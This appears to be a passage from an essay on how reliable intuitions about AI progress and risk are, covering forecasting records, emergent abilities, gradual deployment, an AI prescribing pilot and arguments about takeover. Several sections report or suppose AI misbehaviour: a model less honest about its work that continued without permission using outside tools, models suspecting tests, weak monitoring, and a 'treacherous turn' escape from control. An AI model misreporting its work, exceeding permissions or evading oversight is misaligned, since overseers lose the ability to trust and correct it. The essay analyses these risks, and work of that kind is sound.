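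The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a June 2026 survey, which repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. The panelists also forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive and how METR's time horizons would grow in the near term. In the panel's tenth round, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the forecasts for a world with rapid AI progress included a ten-year jump in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate. Researchers can check the METR forecasts within months, but they can't check the 2040 forecasts soon enough to learn much from them.

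### When the machines came late

Researchers have also expected too much. Herbert Simon, the psychologist who described intuition as recognition, was a founder of AI and helped write some of its first programs. In 1957 he and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Hardly anyone had more experience with AI, but his came from programs that solved small, well-defined problems.

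In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a running list of news relevant to AI predictions, includes an August 2026 report that AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them. Hinton's forecast combined a claim about how well AI would read scans with a claim about whether radiologists would still be needed. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for difficult cases, so software could match them on many scans without making them unnecessary.

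Car companies made similar mistakes. In 2016 Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. It missed that date, and the company it had funded to develop the technology shut down in 2022. A car can drive well almost all the time and still be unfit for use, because one rare mistake can kill someone. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, but took years to expand to several other cities.

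Recent forecasts have tended to be too low for tests with clear right answers, while some of the most famous forecasts about jobs and driving were too high. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest fit this pattern, since they expected AI to become reliable on images altered to fool it sooner than it did. But it's easy to find a pattern in a handful of cases after the fact. These forecasts also come from different decades, and one came from a car maker with commercial reasons to promise an early date.

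### Which surprises get remembered

On September 1, 2026, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch told his colleague Lance Fortnow that he would write about AI doing mathematics once it solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Both thought this might not happen for a while. One week later, OpenAI announced that it had solved the one about the equations of fluid flow. Gasarch (2026) recounts this misjudgment in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*. He also recalls suggesting in May that an impressive AI result in geometry might be a rare event, but OpenAI solved ten more open problems in August.

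People repeat stories like this because the forecasts failed so badly. If OpenAI had solved nothing that month, few people would remember the conversation. A list of such stories therefore can't show how often researchers underestimate AI, because it leaves out most of the forecasts that turned out to be right.

A more complete record of one person's guesses shows errors in both directions. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, lists his past predictions about the Unique Games Conjecture, a conjecture about how hard it is to find even roughly correct solutions to certain problems. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was far too early. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but it took about seven months.

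People can also remember a forecast as more wrong than it was. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a forecaster revisits her January predictions about what AI would do that year. By early March, her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could finish already looked much too low. After a run of AI proofs, she decided she had also been wrong to predict that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. When she went back to score that prediction, it was less clear than she had assumed that it had failed.

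The choice of benchmark also favors underestimates. Researchers build new tests that current systems fail, because they learn little from tests that systems already pass. If a system scores 7 percent, a forecast of 13 percent can be at most 13 points too high, but it can be 87 points too low. Even unbiased forecasters would therefore make their largest errors by guessing too low. To judge them fairly, we have to consider the probabilities they gave as well as the size of their errors. The forecasts for 2022 still look bad by that measure, because the forecasters gave so little chance to a large jump.

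### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Minerva raised the best score on the MATH benchmark from 7 to 50 percent in a single step. If AI often improves like this, forecasters may have no early signs to learn from. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples, such as three-digit addition, where models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved steeply.

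In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo traced many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model zero for a sum with one wrong digit, the same as for nonsense. When they instead measured how close each answer was to the correct one, the same models improved smoothly with size. In a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the apparent cases of emergence came from two ways of scoring, neither of which gave partial credit. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by scoring them more harshly.

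Suppose a system must get all 50 steps of a task right, it can't correct its mistakes, and a mistake on one step doesn't affect its chance of getting the others right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

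As accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 90 percent, a researcher who tried the whole task 100 times would probably see no successes and might conclude that the system was making no progress. As accuracy rises from 90 to 99 percent, success on the whole task rises from 0.5 to 61 percent, which looks like a sudden new ability. A researcher who measured accuracy on each step would have seen steady improvement and could have worked out roughly when the system would start to succeed.

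Schaeffer and colleagues give a reason to hope that better measurement can make AI more predictable, but they don't show that the jumps are unimportant. A system that usually fails somewhere along the way is of little use to a company that wants software to complete a 50-step job, or to a criminal who wants it to carry out a 50-step attack. Both would notice little change for a long time and then a lot of change quickly. People's intuitions about AI come mostly from seeing whether it finishes the jobs they give it, and that is the measure that rises steeply.

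Later work showed that giving partial credit removes some of the surprises but not all of them. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, even with partial credit, models did no better than chance until their prediction error on ordinary text fell below a certain level. The same year Schaeffer and other colleagues studied multiple-choice tests, where a model's score depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one. This makes the score much harder to predict from smaller models.

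*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses "emergence" in a stricter sense, taken from the study of complex systems. In this sense, a property is emergent if a description with a few variables can replace one with very many. Temperature, for example, lets engineers ignore the motion of individual molecules. A jump in test scores doesn't show that anything like this has happened inside a model.

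Steinhardt drew a broader lesson in early 2022, before most of this dispute. His series *More is different for AI* takes its name from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large amounts of something can behave in ways that small amounts do not. It contrasts an engineering approach, which extends measured trends, with a philosophical one, which relies more on thought experiments and general arguments. Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, gives four examples from AI:

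- Around 1995, storage became cheap enough for programs to learn from large collections of data.
- Around 2015, faster computers made very deep neural networks practical.
- In 2020, GPT-3 could do new tasks after seeing a few examples, although nobody had trained it to do so.
- In 2021, researchers found that a network could memorize its training problems within 1,000 steps, fail on new ones for a long time, and then learn to solve nearly all of them by a million steps.

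The gaps between these dates shrink from 20 years to one. Steinhardt concludes that relying only on trend extrapolation is self-defeating, because one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. He admits that his list may overrepresent recent changes, because they are easier to remember. A commenter objected that he had no evidence that philosophical arguments were a better way to predict such changes. Steinhardt replied that he wanted researchers to use data and philosophical arguments roughly equally. He thought most relied on data for about 95 percent of their predictions.

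### Gut feeling against method

Trend extrapolation still has a better record than a sense of what seems hard. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which people forecast the best scores on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. The median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Judging from the reasons a few dozen people gave, the Cybench forecast was too low partly because they focused on how hard the test was instead of extending the existing trend in scores.

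This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, which are stable cues and practice with clear feedback. Someone who forecasts next year's score on an existing test can use the recent trend as a cue and will know within a year whether she was right. If she forecasts when machines will do every job, she has no tested cue and may not live to see the answer. Even for next year's score, a change in method can make the recent trend useless as a cue, as Minerva did for anyone who expected MATH scores to keep rising slowly.

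Professional forecasters practice under good conditions, because they answer many questions and get a score for each. AI systems now forecast about as well as they do. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professionals with a team of the ten best forecasting programs. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On the individual leaderboard, four of the professionals still beat every program. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate comparison in July 2026.

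The programs' scores are no reason to trust their forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive, because the scores come from questions that were resolved within months. Superforecasters had excellent records on questions of that kind, and they gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance. Skill at forecasting elections or prices may carry over only partly to forecasting AI. But the programs can answer thousands of questions about AI, and researchers should be able to measure their accuracy by scoring each answer.

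### How near is a proof that P ≠ NP?

Experience seems to count for little when two leading experts disagree about a problem. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Suppose someone at Facebook wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every possible group. Most experts believe that no fast method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

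Fortnow, who uses the Facebook example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), has worked on such questions for decades. On December 3, 2026, he repeated his old prediction that he would not live to see a proof "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible fast method fails, including any neural network, and nobody really understands why neural networks work so well. He compared using language models on the problem to having many cavemen cooperate to reach the moon.

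Eight days earlier Scott Aaronson, another leading expert, had written that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was not far off. AI systems had settled several of the field's oldest questions within days. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most struck by an OpenAI proof that the work of multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers) must grow at least as fast as their size raised to the power 9/4. He had never expected proving any such limit with an exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

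Aaronson's inference is reasonable, but he may have misjudged how hard the problems were. He had ranked two unsolved problems as about equally hard, and AI then solved one of them. Either AI is now close to solving the other, or the matrix problem was always much easier. His ranking was itself an intuition about unsolved problems. The result also embarrassed colleagues of his who had been extremely confident that the true power was exactly 2. Aaronson had doubted this because he saw no strong argument on either side.

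Fortnow's record gives some reason to doubt his predictions about AI. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in and verifying the details of the informal proofs in his papers. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years, and says he has given up predicting what it will prove next. He makes an exception for P versus NP, which he thinks needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

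A reader of Computational Complexity objected that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. To be sure that AI won't find a proof soon, Fortnow would then have to be sure that people wouldn't find one in centuries. His sense of the problem's difficulty comes from watching people fail to solve it at human speed, and Aaronson's comes partly from one extraordinary week. Neither has had the repeated feedback that would make their judgments reliable, though Aaronson had learned to be careful about saying what AI could not do soon. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner where someone asked whether AI would need several more years to prove that conjecture, which dates from 1859. He told them not to be sure, and woke up the next morning to news of a proof.

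### Do experts agree about safety research?

AI safety researchers have to judge which projects are worth doing, and they get less feedback than mathematicians, who can check a proof. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, the others agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

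The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was still strongly confident afterward, people who had not been in the discussion agreed with her 68 percent of the time, up from 59 percent before the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, and estimated that experts would agree on 77 percent of them. The best AI model matched the experts' choices on 60 percent.

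The low initial agreement may exaggerate the problem, because proposals by the same AI model could be too similar in quality to rank reliably. But even when experts agree, they can share a mistaken preference, and no one has carried out all these projects to see which ones made AI safer. The engineer can't settle her doubts by asking one safety researcher for a quick opinion, since another might well give her the opposite answer.

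### From abilities to danger

Someone who has repeatedly underestimated what AI can do should give more weight to the engineer's first step and expect less time to prepare for whatever highly capable systems turn out to do. But we can infer little about a system's goals from its abilities, so these underestimates are little evidence for the engineer's other steps.

Researchers' answers seem to reflect this difference. In all three AI Impacts surveys, the median researcher gave about a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, even though the expected date for machines that can do every task became 13 years earlier between the last two surveys. This is weak evidence, because the respondents weren't exactly the same in each survey, and 5 percent is a round number of the kind people choose when they have little to go on.

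In the 2022 tournament, the typical AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave less than 0.4 percent. The experts had also predicted AI benchmark results more accurately, but that may not be a reason to trust them more about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on the questions that had been resolved and how worried they were about the long term. The experts may have known more about language models without knowing more about what such models would do with power.

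Forecasters will need different questions to show whether they can judge danger. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population. It also asked about smaller harms from AI, financial losses from cybercrime, and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Those smaller questions could be resolved within a few years, and would test judgments about harm more directly than forecasting another mathematics score.

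## Can gradual deployment keep intuition calibrated?

Forecasters who judge the danger of AI need outcomes to check their answers against, and AI companies supply some whenever they release a system. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment relies on this. The company releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what it learns from one to make the next safer. If the policy works, the argument from range is much weaker. People would never have to judge a mind far outside their experience, because they would gain experience with each system before a somewhat more capable one was released.

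### The case for small steps

In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI admits that ideas that look sound on paper often work out oddly in practice. It therefore wants to release weaker AI systems first, so that people get more than "one shot to get it right".

By 2025 OpenAI was treating gradual change as a fact as well as a goal. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. The company now expects the first such system to be one point in a series. If the change will be sudden, current systems are only practice for it, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI gives this as its reason for holding back the language model GPT-2 in 2019. If the change is gradual, developers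 can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI in fact released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, which looks more like an early case of iterative deployment than an alternative to it. Brundage also thought the new statement pushed the company toward releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. That would be a poor rule for learning from feedback, since early signs of a new kind of failure are usually ambiguous.

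The best-known argument that progress will be gradual is in Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. So before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly less intelligent one that already transforms the economy and military power. Specifically, he predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with the alternative. The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown.

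His argument gives a reason to expect intermediate systems. It doesn't show that people will have enough time with them to learn much, or that what they learn will apply to the next system.

### What 500 acne patients can show

A program in Utah shows how learning in steps works under good conditions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state let Nolla Health use AI to prescribe acne treatments, with three stages of physician review. The table lists the stages described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), alongside what a perfect record at each stage would show. A failure is a prescription that the reviewing physician judges unsafe.

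| Patients | What physicians review | Upper bound on the failure rate if they find no failures |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Every prescription, afterward | 0.6% |
| Everyone later | A 10 percent sample, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Falls slowly as the sample grows |

The percentages come from a short calculation. If each prescription has a chance *p* of being a failure, the chance of *n* prescriptions in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record had less than a 5 percent chance of happening, which means solving

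(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

When *p* is small, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred cases without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 3 percent, and 500 give 0.6 percent. The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be zero. But an AI with a 1 percent failure rate would have a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred cases without a failure.

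Before the company can move to the next stage, Utah requires 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious harm to patients and written approval from the state. If physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 10 percent. Physicians can also stop a bad prescription in the first stage, so an absence of harm there depends on both the AI and the physicians.

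Rare failures take far more cases to rule out. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 10,000, physicians would have to review 30,000 prescriptions without finding a failure. If they reviewed only 10 percent of prescriptions, the AI would have to issue about 300,000. Checking every reported side effect helps, but only with harms that patients notice.

All of this assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones. Nolla has made that likely by restricting the program. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it takes only adults, excludes severe acne, offers no oral medicines and limits the AI to preapproved treatments. If Nolla later added isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects, 500 safe prescriptions for creams and gels would show little about how well the AI prescribed it.

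An earlier Utah program, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, takes this into account. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so the count restarts with every new class. The program also shows that use by ordinary patients is not a complete test, because a few people trying to fool an AI can find failures that thousands of honest patients would never run into. After about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions that outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities.

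A new general-purpose AI model is more like a new class of drug than like the 501st acne patient, because developers build it to do things the last one couldn't. How much people can learn from the old model about the new one depends on how similar the two are, and the number of clean cases doesn't measure that.

### Can people learn fast enough?

The Utah pilot will run for a year. Nolla can keep its acne program the same for that long, but the most capable AI systems keep changing. If the length of software tasks that AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's November figures suggest, the best systems will be able to finish tasks about ten times as long by the time the results are in.

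Progress can be continuous and still leave little time. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a discussion of a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, illustrates this with Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the points a millimeter away, but nobody would want to ski down it. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. On that schedule, Christiano would be right that a slightly worse version comes first, but it might come only a few months earlier. If so, a regulator who needed a year of data on each version would not finish collecting it before developers replaced that version.

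The public also sees fewer of the steps than developers do, because companies use new systems themselves before releasing them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments by mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents had taken over much of the work of fixing their technical problems. A person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took an agent four to eight hours. These interventions give people feedback on where the agents go wrong, and they will become rarer as the agents improve.

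Developers could respond by slowing down. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate for international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". The goal is sensible, but it implies that development won't keep moving in steps small enough to learn from unless someone limits their size.

### Getting used to a risk

Even with time to adjust, people may get used to AI without getting better at judging it. In the popular version of the Turing test, a machine passes if people who exchange messages with it can't tell that it isn't human. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalls that machines passed this milestone and "daily life just kept going". People may have stayed calm because they correctly saw that chatbots would not change much at first, or they may just have stopped being surprised.

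We can't tell which of these happened from their calmness, but we might be able to from their predictions. Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated AI on the same exam two years running, despite getting feedback. Experience doesn't always make people calmer. Carlsmith gives the example of people who became more worried after trying GPT-4.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a well-known case of people getting used to a danger. On several flights in the early 1980s, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalization of deviance. In January 1986, NASA launched *Challenger* on a morning much colder than any earlier launch. The cold stiffened the seals, one of them failed, and all seven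 people aboard died.

The shuttle had flown 24 times before that without losing a crew. By the same calculation as for the acne patients, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with losing about one flight in eight. Some NASA managers had put the risk at one in 100,000, but 24 flights were far too few to support that figure. The cold also made the last launch riskier than the earlier ones, so even a much longer record of warm-weather launches would have been a poor guide to it.

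Someone who has used AI every day for three years without harm is in a similar position. She has good evidence that the systems she used rarely harm people who use them as she did. She has much less evidence about more capable systems that companies put in charge of more important things, though she may well feel just as relaxed about them.

### Failures that weak systems can't show

The *Challenger* engineers had damaged seals as a warning, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) has argued that the most dangerous failures of AI may give no such sign in weaker systems. In 2022 he described a "sharp left turn", a point at which he expects an AI's abilities to begin carrying over to many new fields at once, while the training that made its goals acceptable does not carry over equally well. He argues that false beliefs get corrected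 in every field because plans based on them tend to fail, but a wrong goal isn't corrected in the same way, since an AI can reason well and still achieve it.

Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who had more surviving children. It produced brains that can design rockets, though that ability helped nobody in the ancestral environment. People also used those brains to invent contraception, which lets them have fewer children. If AI develops in a similar way, years of good behavior by weaker systems would show only that developers knew how to train weaker systems to behave well.

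Human evolution is also the usual evidence that abilities can grow suddenly. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo sets out the argument that humans became vastly more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years of the two lines separating, which was very quick by the standards of earlier evolution. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Christiano's answer that evolution selects for fitness in the present environment rather than intelligence, so an ability can change little for ages and then improve quickly once it happens to increase fitness. AI companies want useful systems at every stage, so they are less likely to miss a large, easy improvement. Ngo's criticism of this answer moved him only slightly toward expecting very fast progress, and he calls the arguments speculative.

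The AI researcher Quintin Pope made a different reply in 2023, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He thinks human abilities grew quickly once culture let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned, instead of starting again with little more than their genes. AI developers have no such untapped source of gains, since their systems already learn from a large part of what people have written, and this weakens the comparison with evolution considerably.

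A smooth rise in ability can still produce a sudden change in what a system can get away with, a simpler problem that neither reply addresses. Suppose that escaping human control took 50 steps and that a single mistake would reveal the attempt. As in the earlier example of a 50-step task, raising accuracy on each step from 90 to 99 percent would turn almost certain failure into likely success. A system able to estimate its own chances might not try until they were good, a possibility that Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Observers would then have no failed attempts to learn from. A lack of attempts by weak systems is therefore poor evidence about strong ones, though this doesn't show that any system would want to escape.

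AI companies' own safety reports have relied heavily on the limitations of their models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company's confidence in releasing models had so far come from those limitations, and that it would soon need safeguards it could depend on. Anthropic's assessments have become less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged there to be a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. For July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

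METR examined that rating in October 2026, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that a higher risk would have been discovered. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

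If METR is right, AI models have a good safety record so far because their abilities are limited. There is no reason to expect an immediate accident, but the record is almost no evidence of how safe later models will be, since each new model removes some of that limitation.

### When a model suspects a test

Developers try to fill this gap by testing models in artificial situations where misbehavior is possible but harmless. These tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's newest model voices suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

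A run of 1,000 tests without a failure puts an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on a model's failure rate in tests. That bound doesn't apply elsewhere if the model behaves differently there, just as speeds measured beside speed cameras don't show how fast people drive on other roads. A model that says it may be in a test could still behave the same way in both settings, but researchers can't assume that it does.

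Tests before release can miss failures that appear in ordinary use, which is to some extent an argument for gradual deployment. In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work on a problem for a very long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains that the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

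### Models that companies held back

Feedback is useful only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI acted on it repeatedly in 2026. In August it told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

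In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely than its predecessor to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release.

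This is good evidence for the policy of small steps. OpenAI could tell that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse because it had a similar, slightly older model for comparison. If the company had jumped to a far more capable system, it would have had no close comparison and might not have known how much dishonesty to expect. The decision was also expensive, which makes it more convincing than a promise.

It is still one company's decision about faults that ordinary tests could reveal. Zeff describes it as a rare case, and developers don't all respond to danger the same way. Days before OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work in August, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In Utah, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked in March for a halt to the prescription-renewal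 program. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found in July that the program was still running and that Doctronic expected to soon stop having doctors review every order. The board members may have been too cautious, since nobody had reported serious harm, but warnings like theirs are of no use if a program continues until serious harm occurs.

The engineer who finds an AI takeover absurd never used GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI and its rivals keep the worst models from the public, in everyday life she will encounter only models that passed screening, much as the personnel manager described earlier knew only the applicants she had hired. Better screening will protect the engineer, but it will also make AI look safer to her than it does to the people who do the screening. To correct for this, she would have to give weight to reports about models she has never tried, and those reports come mostly from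 the companies that built them.

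## Can skeptics still reject the conclusion as implausible?

Suppose the engineer admits that she can infer little from her everyday use of AI about systems more capable than any person, and that her sense that the conclusion is absurd is weak evidence against it. She could still make a Moorean shift, rejecting one of the four steps because she is surer that the conclusion is false than that every step is true. But she now needs grounds for doubting the conclusion other than how it sounds, and skeptics have offered several.

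### The things at stake are familiar

An AI takeover would involve seizing power stations, armies, shops and governments, and people know a lot about how hard that is. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI driving them to extinction and turn the computers off. Steven Pinker's advice was not to build an all-powerful malevolent computer.

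Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument. The fuller version is that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy, so people would have many chances to stop it. They think most of these chances would come too late, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to many places. They find it more promising to stop before anyone builds such a system, but developers would have to recognize the danger and agree to hold back. When a 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined.

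Their answer about the later checkpoints is weaker than it looks. They infer from the definition of a superintelligence that it would probably get around each obstacle, but we can't learn from a definition how much anyone can achieve by persuasion or hacking. A better answer is that we are familiar with the things at stake but not with the cause. Someone who has lived in a valley all her life knows its houses, roads and cattle, but she can't judge from that whether the new dam upstream will hold.

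Swoboda and colleagues also examine two popular arguments that have less to do with whether a takeover is plausible. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Even if true, this wouldn't make extinction less likely, and they find little evidence for it. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The other argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless or malicious, so guarding against those failings is enough. They reply that people may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter.

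Grace uses familiar evidence in a different way, to ask how much power intelligence brings. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn only very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary American can buy drinks from across the oceans, because people share and accumulate discoveries. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. So an AI slightly cleverer than the best human might add about as much as one more genius. This is a good reason to doubt that the first superhuman system would quickly take over, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a vast number of such systems could. Grace accepts that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilizations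 probably could.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the appeal to familiar things furthest, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to change the world, but only as fast as people and organizations can adapt. Factory owners, for instance, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them.

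They have kept this view as AI has improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but still expect its effects to be limited mainly by how slowly people and organizations change. They want society to become more resilient, and treat alignment, the effort to give AI acceptable goals, as one defense among many. Narayanan defended the comparison with earlier technologies again in October, in the Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

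However, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, that the framework applies "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. People who fear a takeover often expect such a discontinuity. Slow adoption also limits only what AI can do through willing users. A company that puts off buying a system it distrusts could still be hacked by one. Narayanan and Kapoor's work therefore gives the engineer reason to doubt predictions of sudden economic change, but less reason to doubt that a hostile system could do great harm.

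Watters (2026) rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's label for AI in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on critical perspectives on AI in education. The forum essay *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true. If so, its popularity is poor evidence that it is right, though it could still be right.

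Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are wary of some of their own supporters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5's release, apparently in part because the model disappointed people. They ask how reliable someone's evidence was in the first place if one product can change her view of where AI is heading.

### Both sides rely on intuition

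Doubting intuitions about superhuman AI also weakens the case for expecting a takeover, because nobody has observed the systems that case describes. Ben Goertzel thought both sides in his dispute with the Singularity Institute started with intuitions and then looked for arguments. According to *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, he told his opponent that "in my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition".

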